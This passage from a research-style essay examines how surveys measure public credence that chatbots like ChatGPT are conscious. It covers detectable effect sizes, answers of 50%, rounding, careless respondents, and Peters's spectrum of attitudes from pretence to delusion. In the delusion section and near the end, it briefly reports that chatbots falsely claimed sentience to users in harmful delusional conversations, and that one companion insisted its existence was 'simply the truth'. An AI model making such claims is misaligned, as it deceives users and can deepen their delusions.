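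Detecting a smaller effect requires more people. If individual changes in credence have a standard deviation of 20 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups requires about 250 people in each, and a 2-point difference requires about 1,600. With the same spread and groups as small as those in the Replika study, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. Much larger experiments are feasible. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes one that followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks to study chatbots and loneliness. If researchers split that many people into two equal groups and asked them a percent-chance question at the start and end, they could detect an average effect of about 1 point.

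## Confusion, guessing and answers made up on the spot

A large enough panel could detect a one-point change in the numbers people give, but this would be a change in credence only if the numbers expressed credences. A respondent may type 40 with a different idea of consciousness in mind than the researchers meant, or because 40 sounds vague, or to finish the survey and get paid. These problems leave different patterns in the data, so researchers can check for each of them. People who understand the question but don't mean their answer literally are a separate case.

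### Seeing red and feeling pain

Many philosophers think that anyone who has experiences already grasps what phenomenal consciousness is. In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Sytsma and Machery (2009) tested this by giving philosophers and laypeople a short story about either a person or a simple robot. In one version, the person or robot picked out a red box from red, blue and green ones and put it in front of a door. In the other, the red box gave an electric shock, and the person or robot did not try to move it again. Respondents rated whether the person or robot had seen red, or felt pain, from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes").

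Sytsma and Machery found that philosophers denied that a robot saw red or felt pain, whereas laypeople denied that it felt pain but tended to agree that it saw red. For philosophers, seeing red and feeling pain are both standard examples of experience, so someone who shares their concept should treat the two alike. Sytsma and Machery concluded that laypeople have a different concept, closely linked to valence (whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant). Sytsma later abandoned this explanation and proposed instead that people think of colours as belonging to objects and of pain as belonging to the injured part of the body.

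The result has held up well in repeat studies, including one by a project that tried to replicate 40 experiments in philosophy, but what it means is more doubtful. Talbot argued that people had answered by quick intuition and might answer differently on reflection. In reply, *On the Relevance of Folk Intuitions* (Sytsma and Machery, 2012) reported the same pattern when people were prompted to reflect. *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (Sytsma, 2018) examines another objection, that laypeople may take "seeing red" to mean only detecting the colour, as a camera does. But when Sytsma offered "detecting" as a separate option, people were still willing to say that the robot saw the colour. Sytsma and Ozdemir also tried "experiencing red" and "experiencing pain", and laypeople still granted the robot the first but not the second.

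Wyrwa (2022) objects more broadly, in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, that studies haven't established whether laypeople have the philosophers' concept. Seeing red and feeling pain have a lot in common besides being experiences. For example, both are automatic and both carry information that helps an animal survive, so people who group them together may not be doing so because of how they feel. To find out whether people group states by how they feel, researchers would need to ask about every kind of experience, including emotions, mental images and thoughts, and also about mental states that don't feel like anything. Wyrwa checked 16 papers and found none that did this.

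A survey can partly avoid the question by supplying a definition. In *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Peressini (2014) tested how people understand experience and "experiencers", the beings that have it. According to Wyrwa, Peressini had explained to participants what an experiencer was, so the study measured how they used a new concept rather than the one they already had. This is a fault in a study of the lay concept, but a survey about credence needs respondents to use the concept it gives them. If they do, it doesn't matter what they previously meant by "conscious".

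If a survey doesn't define "conscious", respondents could mean many things by it. Sytsma and Snater's *Supplemental Materials for "Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will"* lists dictionary senses of the word that include being aware of one's surroundings, knowing what one is doing, and acting deliberately. Someone with one of these senses in mind could sincerely say there is a 90% chance that ChatGPT is conscious without thinking it has any experiences.

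If many people read the word this way, their answers should rise with their opinion of the chatbot's abilities and fall when researchers add a definition. A simple check is to ask the same question about a security camera that recognises faces. Someone who also gives the camera a 90% chance of being conscious either takes "conscious" to mean "detects things" or holds an unusual theory of consciousness, and a follow-up question could show which.

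### What people think consciousness requires

Before giving their full definition of subjective experience, Dreksler and colleagues asked some respondents to choose which of eight capacities something needs in order to be conscious. Others answered the same question about sentience or agency.

| Needed for consciousness | Public (266 people) | AI researchers (197 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 88% | 79% |
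| Perception and awareness | 87% | 65% |
| Emotions | 61% | 36% |
| Motivation and action | 59% | 50% |
| Free will | 59% | 49% |
| Intelligence | 53% | 52% |
| Positive or negative experiences | 53% | 32% |
| Subjective experience | 51% | 53% |

Philosophers usually equate consciousness with subjective experience, but only about half of each group thought consciousness required it, and the public chose it less often than any other option. At least 26 of the 266 must have said that consciousness requires "having and experiencing emotions" but not "having experiences that feel like something". Those two answers are consistent only if an emotion can be experienced without feeling like anything. Dreksler and colleagues suggest that respondents may think of these concepts differently from philosophers, that the one-line descriptions may not have conveyed the intended meaning, or that people may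 not have read them closely.

Because the public expects a conscious being to have many traits, confusion about the concept can lower estimates as well as raise them. Someone who thinks consciousness requires self-awareness, emotions and free will can deny that ChatGPT is conscious and still think it might have some dim experience.

The AI researchers distinguished perceiving from experiencing more sharply than the public did. When asked which capacities some AI system probably already had, 41% of the researchers chose perception and awareness but only 17% chose subjective experience, compared with 25% and 18% of the public. At least 24% of the researchers therefore thought a system could perceive and be aware of the world without having experiences. Sytsma and Machery's laypeople may have thought of the robot that saw red in a similar way.

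Dreksler and colleagues also suspect that stressing pleasure and pain makes people more sceptical. AI researchers' average estimate for 2024 was 5% for systems able to suffer and 12% for systems with subjective experience, even though the survey's definition of subjective experience had already mentioned pain.

That drop isn't in itself a sign of confusion. Anything that suffers has subjective experience, but something could have subjective experience without suffering, so a coherent person's estimate for suffering can be much lower than their estimate for subjective experience, but never higher. To find out whether the emphasis matters, researchers could ask everyone the same question about subjective experience and vary only the examples, using seeing and hearing for half the respondents and pleasure and pain for the other half. If the second group gave lower estimates, the difference would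 be due to the examples.

### Fifty-fifty

People who understand the question may still have no idea of the answer, and many of them say 50. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, looked at surveys that asked for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and got an odd spike of answers at 50. In two studies, they found that the spike appeared when people had to give their own number and vanished when they chose from a scale with the options marked. They concluded that some people write 50 to mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea.

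Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then whether each answer was a good estimate or they didn't know. People said they didn't know more often after answering 50% than after other answers. The answers followed by "don't know" were also less closely related to people's age and illnesses, so they contained less information about the actual risk.

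A group of these answers can raise an average a good deal. Suppose that 15% of a sample answer 50 because they have no idea whether ChatGPT is conscious, and everyone else gives an average of 8%. The mean will be

0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 8 = 14.3%

The mean is nearly double the mean among people with an opinion, although nobody has become more inclined to think that ChatGPT is conscious. The spike moves the mean by its share of the sample times the distance between 50 and everyone else's average, here 0.15 × 42, or 6.3 points. If everyone else's average for 2100 were 60%, the same spike would lower the mean by 1.5 points. These answers therefore inflate the estimate of how likely people think conscious AI is today, and shrink the rise they appear to expect over the century.

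In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the public's mean estimate for 2024 was 16%. At least three-quarters of the answers were 25% or lower, so at most a quarter of respondents could have answered 50%. If a full quarter did, the others would have averaged 5%. If a tenth did, the others would have averaged about 12.5%. Answers of 50% affect the median of 5% much less, because removing a tenth of the sample from the upper half only moves the median to a slightly lower place in the ranking.

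Researchers can't simply delete answers of 50%, because some people mean them. *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions* analysed four questions from the US Health and Retirement Study and found that rounding could explain almost all the 50s on three of them. Someone like Carla, whose credence was 45%, may well round it to 50.

Answers other than 50% can also be uninformative. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, looked for contradictions in people's answers to questions about the stock market. For instance, a person may say that a $1,000 investment will be worth at least $600 in a year and then give only a 50% chance that it will be worth more than $500. By this method, at least 65% of the 50% answers were uninformative, but at least 30% of the uninformative answers were other numbers, mostly multiples of 5 or 10.

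The easiest way to check whether people are unsure is to ask them. In 2008, the Health and Retirement Study asked people who gave a 50% chance that shares would rise whether they thought a rise and a fall were about equally likely or were just unsure. A survey about ChatGPT could ask everyone, whatever number they gave, whether they were just unsure. For data already collected, *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) offers two ways to estimate how many 50s a marked scale would have produced and to spread the excess over the other answers. This gives a better picture of the group, but it can't identify which individuals had no idea.

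### Rounding and very small chances

Most people also round the chances they do have in mind. In the Health and Retirement Study, answers that aren't multiples of 5 are rare and mostly near 0 or 100. According to *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, about half of respondents give finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about 5% do the reverse. The paper proposes inferring how a person rounds from their other answers, then treating each answer as a range. If someone uses only multiples of 10 throughout a survey, their "10%" for ChatGPT could mean anything from 5% to 15%. The same answer from someone who elsewhere writes 3 and 12 probably means close to 10%.

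Rounding matters most at zero. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% and rounds to the nearest 5 will answer 0, and an analyst will count them as ruling out consciousness. The share of people who think there is some chance could therefore be higher than the share who give a number above zero.

Other errors push low estimates upwards. Someone who believes the chance is 1% can understate it by at most 1 point but can overstate it by up to 99. If ten people all believe 1%, and eight write 1, one writes 0 and one carelessly writes 20, their average will be 2.8%. People also tend to overestimate how common rare events are. When asked how many Americans die of various causes, for example, they generally overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones.

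No one knows the true probability that a chatbot is conscious, so to check for overstatement, researchers could add a question with a known answer, such as the chance that a fair coin will land heads ten times in a row, which is about 0.1%. A respondent who answers 5% to that probably uses 5% for anything very unlikely, including a conscious chatbot. Quite a few people might do this, in which case the public's median of 5% for 2024 would partly reflect the use of 5% to mean "very unlikely".

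Having people mark a line instead of typing a percentage would also help. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, randomly assigned a representative Dutch sample to type a percentage, to mark it on a line from 0% to 100%, or to use a similar line with a magnifier that appeared when they clicked. Both lines led to fewer answers of 0, 50 and 100 than the typed format, especially among people who were less comfortable with numbers. Answers given on the lines also predicted health outcomes at least as well as typed ones.

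### Answers put together during the survey

Someone asked about ChatGPT may have no existing opinion to round or misreport. *Dismissing "Don't Know" Responses to Perceived Risk Survey Items Threatens the Validity* argues that people have to form a perception of a health risk and may not have done so by the time a researcher asks. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) makes this claim about political opinions in general. On this account, most people hold a mixture of considerations that point in different directions, and they answer a pollster's question from whichever ones come to mind. The psychologist Roger Tourangeau and colleagues similarly divide answering into steps: a person interprets the question, recalls something relevant, forms a judgement from it, and fits the judgement to the available options.

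Suppose Noor has seen a film about a robot that falls in love, has had a touching conversation with Claude, and has a brother who says chatbots only predict the next word. In March she happens to think of the film and answers 40%. In June she has just had lunch with her brother and answers 5%. She was sincere both times, and nothing changed her mind in between.

If many people are like Noor, individual answers should move a lot between two surveys while the average barely moves. People with more conflicting considerations should move more, and earlier questions should affect the answers by bringing particular considerations to mind. A retest can measure how much of the variation is of this kind. If people's circumstances haven't changed, the correlation between their first and second answers should be about

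variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance within a person)

Suppose people's long-run averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each person's answers vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 20. The correlation will be 100 ÷ (100 + 400), or 0.2. If each person's answers vary with a standard deviation of only 5, the correlation will be 100 ÷ (100 + 25), or 0.8.

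In the first case, a single survey would find a standard deviation of about 22 points, mostly because each person's answer would vary from one occasion to the next. Readers might mistake that spread for deep division among the public. The public's estimates for 2024 had a standard deviation of 24 points, and only a retest could show how much of that was lasting disagreement. Dreksler and colleagues list limited prior reflection as one reason their respondents' answers might be unstable.

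Even people with firm views may change their answers. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) draw on 59 surveys to report that about 25% of people typically give a different answer when asked the same question twice. They conclude that neither missing opinions nor badly written questions explain this. PPC Land, a trade publication, describes four randomised experiments in which improved wording made no statistically detectable difference to how often people changed their answers.

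This weakens the case for treating every changed answer as a sign that the person never had an opinion. A retest about chatbots should include a familiar question in the same format, such as the chance of rain on a typical day in April. If answers about consciousness changed more than answers to that question, only the extra change would suggest that people were making up their answers.

An answer made up on the spot can still be informative. Noor's average over many interviews would reflect the balance of what she has seen and heard, and a group's average works in much the same way. But the pollster shouldn't predict from her answer of 40% in March that she will support protecting chatbots in June.

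### A few careless people and a small "yes" group

Some respondents barely read the question. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) compared six sources of online survey participants, with at least 10,000 interviews from each. Pew classed about 4% to 7% of respondents as bogus in the widely used sources where people sign themselves up. These respondents tended to pick positive answers rather than answer at random.

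False answers hardly affect a question that splits the public evenly, but they can ruin an estimate of a rare belief. In a 2022 experiment, 12% of adults under 30 in an opt-in sample told Pew Research Center that they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

Suppose 1,000 people answer "Is ChatGPT conscious?" and 60 of them answer carelessly. If 2% of the other 940 believe that it is, about 19 of them will say yes. If half of the careless people also say yes, that adds 30. The pollster will report that 5% of people think ChatGPT is conscious, but about 60% of those who said yes will not have considered the question. If three-quarters of the careless people say yes, they will account for about 70% of the yes answers.

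Careless answers are a serious worry for the 5% that Public First reported in 2023, because that figure is so small. They are less of a worry for the 18% of the public who told Dreksler and colleagues that an AI system with subjective experience probably existed already. In a sample of 1,000, that would be 180 people, and thirty careless answers would make up only a sixth of them. Only 12 of the 838 members of the public who started that survey failed its attention check, though a single check won't catch everyone who answers carelessly.

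People who say yes carelessly should also say yes to other unlikely things, so researchers could ask whether a brick is conscious, or reuse the question about submarines. Removing people just because their answers about chatbots seem absurd would bias the result toward the researchers' own opinion. Other screening methods carry risks too. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three and found that one of them, matching respondents to voter records, made the estimates worse by removing genuine respondents.

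### Signs that people understood the question

In the 2023 ChatGPT survey, ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness had a correlation of 0.65 with ratings of its capacity for feelings, but were almost unrelated to ratings of its intelligence. If confusion and carelessness explained most of the answers, the correlation with feelings should have been weak.

The 2024 survey by Colombatto and colleagues found much the same. In their statistical model, each extra point ChatGPT received for experience went with a consciousness rating 1.48 points higher, while each extra point for intelligence went with a rating only 0.16 points higher. These figures apply to people who gave very low ratings on the other dimension, because the model allows each link to weaken as the other rating rises. For someone with average ratings, the differences were roughly 1 point and less than 0.1. A model that used only experience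 ratings fitted almost as well as the best one, while a model that used only intelligence ratings fitted far worse.

As in 2023, this counts against the idea that people took "conscious" to mean "clever". It also rules out the possibility that everyone answered at random, because random answers would show no link with either dimension.

A mixture of careful and random respondents is harder to rule out. Random clicking can create a correlation between consciousness and experience ratings, just as it can between consciousness ratings and companion use. It wouldn't create one between consciousness and intelligence ratings, because the average intelligence rating is near the middle of the scale. Real understanding would produce a similar but stronger pattern. With the averages and spreads from the 2024 survey, if 10% of people answered at random and the ratings were unrelated among everyone else,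 the correlation with consciousness ratings would be about 0.23 for experience, well below 0.65, and slightly below zero for intelligence.

Some people also rate everything high. This habit should have made ratings of consciousness and intelligence rise together, so the near-zero correlation between them in 2023 suggests that it was weak. It could still link answers to questions where most people choose the lowest rating, if people who rate things high are the ones who avoid "not at all". Having the same people rate a thermostat would help here too, because researchers could check whether the link for ChatGPT remains after adjusting for those ratings.

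Question order may also have strengthened the link. Everyone in the 2024 survey rated consciousness first and the 20 mental states afterwards. Someone who had just given ChatGPT 60 for consciousness may have felt obliged to attribute some happiness to it. Half of the sample should have rated the mental states first.

Even if the link is real, it doesn't show that people had the philosophers' concept in mind. The ten experience items were all emotions or other pleasant or unpleasant states, so Sytsma and Machery's original explanation also predicts this result: people may hear "conscious" as "able to feel good or bad", which is closer to sentience. The ratings of seeing and hearing in the 2023 survey could help separate the two readings. If people who thought ChatGPT could see and hear but had no emotions still rated it as fairly conscious, they were probably thinking of experience in general.

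## Belief, pretence and the attitudes between them

Someone can understand a question about chatbot consciousness and still give an answer they don't believe. A person who says "She's conscious" about a chatbot might be sincere, playing a game, or defending a favourite product. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that could lie behind such a statement, from marketing to delusion, leaving aside confused and careless answers. The list concerns people who say that a chatbot is conscious. To apply it to people who say there is a 10% chance, we also need to know how each attitude relates to credence.

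### How the attitudes differ

Peters compares the attitudes partly by two kinds of commitment. People have a practical commitment to the claim that a chatbot is conscious if they are disposed to say it, whatever they think privately. They have an epistemic commitment if they treat the claim as true in their own reasoning and decisions. An actor in an advertisement could say every day that a chatbot has feelings without having any epistemic commitment to that claim. Epistemic commitment is stronger when people rely on the claim more widely or keep it despite contrary evidence.

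Peters also asks whether the attitude is a belief, since people can imagine or suppose something without believing it. Finally, an attitude may be pathological, departing from ordinary standards of rationality and mental functioning as a delusion does. The ten attitudes range roughly from weak to strong commitment and fall into six groups.

### Six groups of attitudes

Some people call a chatbot conscious for effect or to fit in, without believing it. The company behind Replika advertises a companion that "cares" but states on a help page that Replika is not a sentient being. Peters calls this strategic pretence, because the company benefits from suggesting sentience and can stop at any time. A survey respondent may say that a chatbot is conscious because that seems to be the expected answer, and a member of a Replika fan forum may say so to support the group. The fan's answer is an example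 of what the political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks call expressive responding, which means giving a survey answer to show loyalty or feeling rather than to report a belief. Peters's political example is that some US conservatives claimed Barack Obama was the antichrist but generally didn't panic, although people who believed it presumably would have.

Peters describes social pressure to say that a model is conscious, but people can also face pressure to deny it. For *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week. One Replika user said he would not feel comfortable telling family and friends about the relationship, because "They would think I am crazy." Someone with that worry might deny that Replika is conscious even if he suspected that it was. A person who dislikes AI companies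 might also answer 0% to show contempt for them while privately thinking the chance is 5%.

Imagination involves more than words, because the person treats the claim as true within a fantasy. Another interviewee, a 52-year-old man, described himself as "married" to his Replika, with a virtual child on the way, but he also called this world "make-believe" and said he was "not ready" to believe that she really had thoughts and emotions. People do something similar with much simpler things. In an experiment by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers of a film described moving geometric shapes as if the shapes wanted things. Datteri (2025) mentions this experiment, which researchers often cite to show that people can attribute a mental state to something without believing it has one.

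Acceptance goes further, since people who accept a claim use it as a premise when they reason and act. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen distinguished it from belief because people can decide to accept something for practical reasons, without judging it to be true, but can't simply decide to believe it. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics, for example, although they know that later physics has replaced it. Petra, who thinks there is a 5% chance that Claude is conscious, might decide to treat it as conscious whenever she uses it, because the precaution is little trouble.

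The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel uses the term "in-between belief" for a state in which it is not right to say either that someone believes a claim or that they don't. One of his examples is a person who sincerely says that all races are equal, and reasons accordingly, but shows racial bias in a test of how quickly people pair words. Peters imagines a chatbot user who sincerely says that chatbots are conscious but, in a similar test, links them with words such as "unaware".

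Full belief is more stable and consistently affects a person's reasoning and decisions. A first-time chatbot user who knows little about AI may reasonably conclude from its fluent conversation that the chatbot is conscious. Peters counts this belief as unbiased if the person would change their mind on learning more. It becomes biased if they ignore or explain away evidence against it, perhaps because they want company.

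Delusions are more rigid still, since psychiatrists define them as beliefs that do not change in the face of conflicting evidence. Peters also looks for harm to the person's ability to function. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots that they reported had harmed them psychologically. They judged that 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking and that the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. One user wrote at length as a prophet and tried to found a church. The researchers chose people who had been through such episodes, so these figures don't measure how common delusions are among chatbot users.

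Scientists have no accepted test for consciousness, so calling a belief in AI consciousness a "delusion" requires care. A person who is certain that Claude is conscious may be overconfident without being ill. Peters gives a much more specific example of a milder delusion, in which a user insists that a companion chatbot loves them, dismisses every objection, and loses a marriage over it.

### Where a 10% credence belongs

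Ben, whose credence that ChatGPT is conscious was 10%, doesn't fit any of the six groups. He isn't pretending, because 10% is also what he tells himself. He doesn't have an in-between belief either, because we can say without qualification that he does not believe ChatGPT is conscious. He has a settled attitude to an uncertain matter, like a weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain.

An in-between belief differs from a credence, even one of 50%. A person who thinks a coin is fair will say that heads and tails are equally likely, bet accordingly, and be surprised by neither, all of which fits a credence of 50%. Someone with an in-between belief says and does things that don't all fit a single credence.

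Rosa, for example, tells her colleagues that there is a 2% chance her companion chatbot is conscious, and she means it. Late at night she lies awake because she was short with it, and if someone asked her then, she would say 60%. Averaging the two answers gives 31%, which doesn't describe her view at either time. A pollster who reached her at work would record 2%, the same as for a confident sceptic.

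It can be hard to tell a divided person like Rosa from someone who is consistently cautious. A 23-year-old ChatGPT user told Manoli and colleagues that he doubted the chatbot was alive but would still hesitate to delete the app, because it would feel like "killing it". This looks like an in-between belief. But a low credence could also justify hesitating, because it is reasonable to keep the app if

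credence × harm of deleting a conscious chatbot > cost of keeping the app

If he thinks the harm would be 1,000 times as bad as the inconvenience of keeping the app, he has a reason to keep it at any credence above 0.1%. But he talked about how deleting it would feel, so he doesn't seem to have made this calculation. Some considerate behaviour also doesn't depend on any credence that the model is conscious. A 33-year-old in the same study said he treated ChatGPT well for his own sake, because mindlessly mistreating it would eventually lead him to mistreat people.

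Full belief normally comes with a high credence, but there is no fixed point at which it starts. Peters draws on the idea of inductive risk, that how much evidence people should require depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Someone who dreads overlooking a conscious being might believe that Claude is conscious at a credence of 70%, while someone more worried about wasting sympathy on machines might withhold belief even at 90%. With a yes-or-no question, the first person would be counted as a believer and the second as a doubter, although the second thinks consciousness is more likely. Asking for a percent chance would rank them correctly.

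However, a percentage doesn't show how a belief responds to evidence. Suppose Sami's credence is 95%, but it drops to 60% when he learns that companies train chatbots to talk about their feelings. Tilda's is 75%, and she has an answer to every objection. On Peters's account, Tilda is more committed because she keeps her belief whatever she hears, even though Sami would have given the higher number in a survey before he learned about the training.

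The table gives the most likely answers for each group, with Ben added for comparison.

| Attitude | Credence that the chatbot is conscious | Answer to "Is it conscious?" | Answer to a percent-chance question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement for effect or to fit in | Any, often low | Whatever suits the audience | High if they are still performing, otherwise their credence |
| Imagination | Usually low | Yes within the game, no outside it | Near 100% within the game, low outside it |
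| Acceptance (Petra) | Any above zero; here 5% | No, or yes as a working assumption | 5% |
| In-between belief (Rosa) | No single stable number | Depends on the moment | 2% at work, 60% late at night |
| Full belief, responsive to evidence (Sami) | High | Yes | High, and lower after good counterevidence |
| Full belief, biased (Tilda) | High | Yes | High, and much the same after counterevidence |
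| Delusion | Usually near 100% | Yes | Usually near 100%, whatever the evidence |
| Firm low credence (Ben) | 10% | No | 10% |

Low and high answers in the last column can each come from several groups. A person who has never used a chatbot might answer 5%. So might someone who is immersed in a relationship with a chatbot and talks all day as if it loved them, because estimating a probability takes them out of the fantasy.

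### Does asking for a percentage filter out pretence?

There is a good case that asking for a probability separates belief from pretence, at least when the answers are low. A fan who wants to defend Replika gains little by saying there is an 8% chance it is conscious. Similarly, people acting out a marriage pretend that the wife loves her husband, not that there is a small chance she does. People who are pretending should therefore mostly answer near 100%, or drop the pretence and give their real credence. A question about chances encourages them to drop it, because they have to consider that the claim might be false.

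If this is right, pretence mostly affects the top of the distribution. Suppose that one in 20 public respondents to the survey by Dreksler and colleagues had typed 100% for 2024 out of loyalty or as part of a game. Those answers would account for 5 points of the group's 16% mean, but removing them would hardly change the median of 5%. The finding that most people give a small chance would still hold, but the measured share who think conscious AI probably already exists could be noticeably too high.

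However, people can give a small number out of politeness. A respondent who is sure that ChatGPT feels nothing may still type 5%, because 0% sounds closed-minded or because the researchers evidently take the question seriously. Peters's conformists look for the answer that seems appropriate. When the choice is between yes and no, that may be yes, but on a scale from 0 to 100 a modest number probably looks safer than either end. Asking for a percentage could therefore reduce play-acting but make it easier for polite people to hide what they believe.

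Some people also refuse on principle to rule anything out. They might give 1% to a conscious chatbot, 1% to a conscious stone and 1% to ghosts. Unlike the polite respondent, they are reporting their real credence, but it reflects their general view about certainty rather than any particular view about chatbots.

There is some evidence that politeness and open-mindedness are not the whole explanation. According to Caviola, people attribute slightly more sentience to AI than to inanimate objects such as stones, though usually less than to ants. If respondents were only being polite or keeping an open mind, they should rate stones as highly as AI. However, these ratings measure how much sentience people think something has, not how likely they think it is to have any. The comparison also uses averages, so a minority who rate AI highly could create the whole gap while everyone else is being polite.

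Someone who answers 5% or 10% is unlikely to be acting out a fantasy or showing loyalty to a product. It is much less clear whether they would bet on that number, and asking for a percentage doesn't settle this. Answers near 100% are the hardest to interpret, since they could come from a believer, a fan, someone absorbed in a game or someone with a delusion.

### What people say when they explain themselves

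Written explanations give some idea of what people mean by their ratings. In *Do You Mind?*, Scott, Niess and colleagues (2023) showed each of 100 people a short video of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, a robot vacuum cleaner or GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. Participants rated the device from 0 ("not conscious at all") to 10 ("highly conscious") and answered open questions online. The researchers counted ratings of 0 and 1 as denials, which left 63 people who attributed some consciousness to the device. They describe a tension between denial and speculation, meaning a contrast between sceptics and people willing to consider the idea.

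They also published every participant's rating, so we can check whether what individuals said matches their ratings. The paper quotes eight people as calling machine consciousness impossible or "unbelievable". Six of them rated their device 0. Of the other two, one gave GPT-3 a 4 and the other gave Alexa a 7.

Two respondents said a machine could never be conscious but still gave ratings well above zero. They may have in-between beliefs. They may also have meant that a machine could never be conscious as a human is, and used the scale to rate something more modest, such as responding to speech. Carelessness is a real possibility too, because the researchers had already rejected 33 other responses as incomplete or clearly automated. Two people are too few to decide between these explanations.

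Conversely, one participant who had rated Alexa 0 imagined a conscious Alexa as a "benevolent entity" that could guide humanity, and worried that it might grow up in an unhealthy environment and pick up hatred and prejudice. The survey had asked everyone to suppose that the device appeared conscious, and this participant could do so in detail without finding it at all plausible.

Manoli and colleagues could ask more because their interviews lasted 45 to 90 minutes. About half of the 15 Replika users thought their companion's humanlike qualities were genuine, and the rest were torn. Most interviewees, including the ChatGPT users, said that their conversations felt real at the time, but that when they thought about what the chatbot was, they realised this could not be so. The researchers call this combination of deep attachment and withheld recognition "bounded personhood". A man quoted in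 *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said that he and his AI companion both knew she was virtual, "but I still feel that she exists."

Surveys probably capture what such people believe on reflection, since a question about probability makes them stop and think. This would help explain a result from the survey that Manoli and colleagues ran alongside the interviews, with 101 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users. Replika users spent hours each week with a companion and reported far more love for their chatbot than ChatGPT users did, yet only 28% of them said that some AI was already sentient, compared with 9% of ChatGPT users.

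People may find it hard to keep feeling and judgement apart for long. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, one AI companion told its user that she didn't need to believe in its existence, because it was "simply the truth". Shevlin (2026) argues in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that treating a chatbot as a fictional character is psychologically unstable when companies design it to seem human. Moore and colleagues found that chatbots claimed to be sentient much more often in longer conversations, although they can't say whether the claims prolonged the conversations or resulted from them. Someone who starts by pretending that a chatbot is conscious may gradually come to believe it, and may not be able to say when that happened.

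### Asking people whether they mean it

Shevlin calls an attribution of a mental state "ironic" if the speaker doesn't intend it literally, as when we discuss what a character in a novel wants, and "unironic" if the speaker would sincerely endorse it on reflection. Researchers could ask people directly whether they mean what they say, but Shevlin says many users of companion chatbots may not know how seriously to take their own words. People's actions can also be evidence of what they believe. The Google engineer Blake Lemoine sought legal representation for one of the company's language models in 2022 and lost his job, and few people would take such risks if they were only pretending.

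The same test works for probabilities. Ben would say no if asked whether he really thinks ChatGPT is conscious, but yes if asked whether he really thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it is. He therefore means his 10% as sincerely as any believer means 100%, and a researcher who asked only the first question would wrongly conclude that he didn't.

Without a follow-up question, researchers need a default way to interpret answers. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) propose reading statements about the mental states of language models literally unless another reading is more plausible. They are discussing what scientists mean when they write that a model "knows" something, but the rule seems sensible for surveys too, where most people have no obvious reason to pretend. Researchers can use it to interpret a respondent's words, but not to establish whether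 the respondent believes them. An actor who says "I love you" on stage, for example, uses the words in their ordinary sense without declaring love.

Shevlin reports that Global Dialogues asked more than 3,000 people in 70 countries about their experience with chatbots, and roughly a third said that at some point they had "believed their AI chatbot to be sentient or conscious". The word "believed" should discourage people who were only playing from saying yes. But "at some point" includes a single evening, so Rosa could truthfully say yes, as could someone who was briefly convinced years ago and now puts the chance at zero. The share who believed it on the day of the survey must have been smaller, perhaps much smaller.

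In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) came closer to asking what people take to be real, though about robots. They asked 66 people, in Swedish, whether today's robots have thoughts and intentions or lack genuine ones, with "don't know" as a third option. They then asked the same question about what robots could have in principle.

| Position | Today's robots | Robots in principle | Kept the position after reflection |
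|---|---|---|---|
| They have, or can have, thoughts and intentions | 3 | 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Don't know | 16 | 20 | 19 of 20 |
| They lack, or cannot have, them | 47 | 34 | 31 of 34 |

Before the last round, which covered robots in principle, participants considered 15 statements about thinking and minds, such as whether thinking requires a nervous system. Only six of the 66 changed their position. Thellman and colleagues suggest that these views are more like beliefs than acceptances, since people can revise an acceptance at will to keep their reasoning consistent. This is weak evidence, as they partly acknowledge. The reflection was short and general, and participants may have remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Someone who held a position out of loyalty, as a fan might, would also have kept it.

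The participants who said they didn't know are the most relevant to credence. On the question about robots in principle, their median confidence in that answer was 4 out of 5, the same as among those who ruled robot minds out, and all but one were still unsure after reflection. The researchers asked about thoughts and intentions, not experiences, and didn't ask for percentages, so we can't tell from their data how many of these participants had a steady credence and how many had no opinion.

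## Tests of whether people hold the probabilities they report

Economists often encourage people to report their real credences by paying them according to what happens. For this to work, the payment has to follow a proper scoring rule, which is a formula under which people expect to do best by reporting their true credence. One such rule is the Brier penalty, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

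penalty = (r − x)²

Here r is the reported probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who reports a 20% chance of rain gets a penalty of 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it stays dry.

Before the outcome is known, someone whose real credence is p expects an average penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report has no effect on the second term, p(1 − p). The first term is a square, so it is smallest when it is zero, which happens only when r equals p. For someone with a credence of 20%, the expected penalties are:

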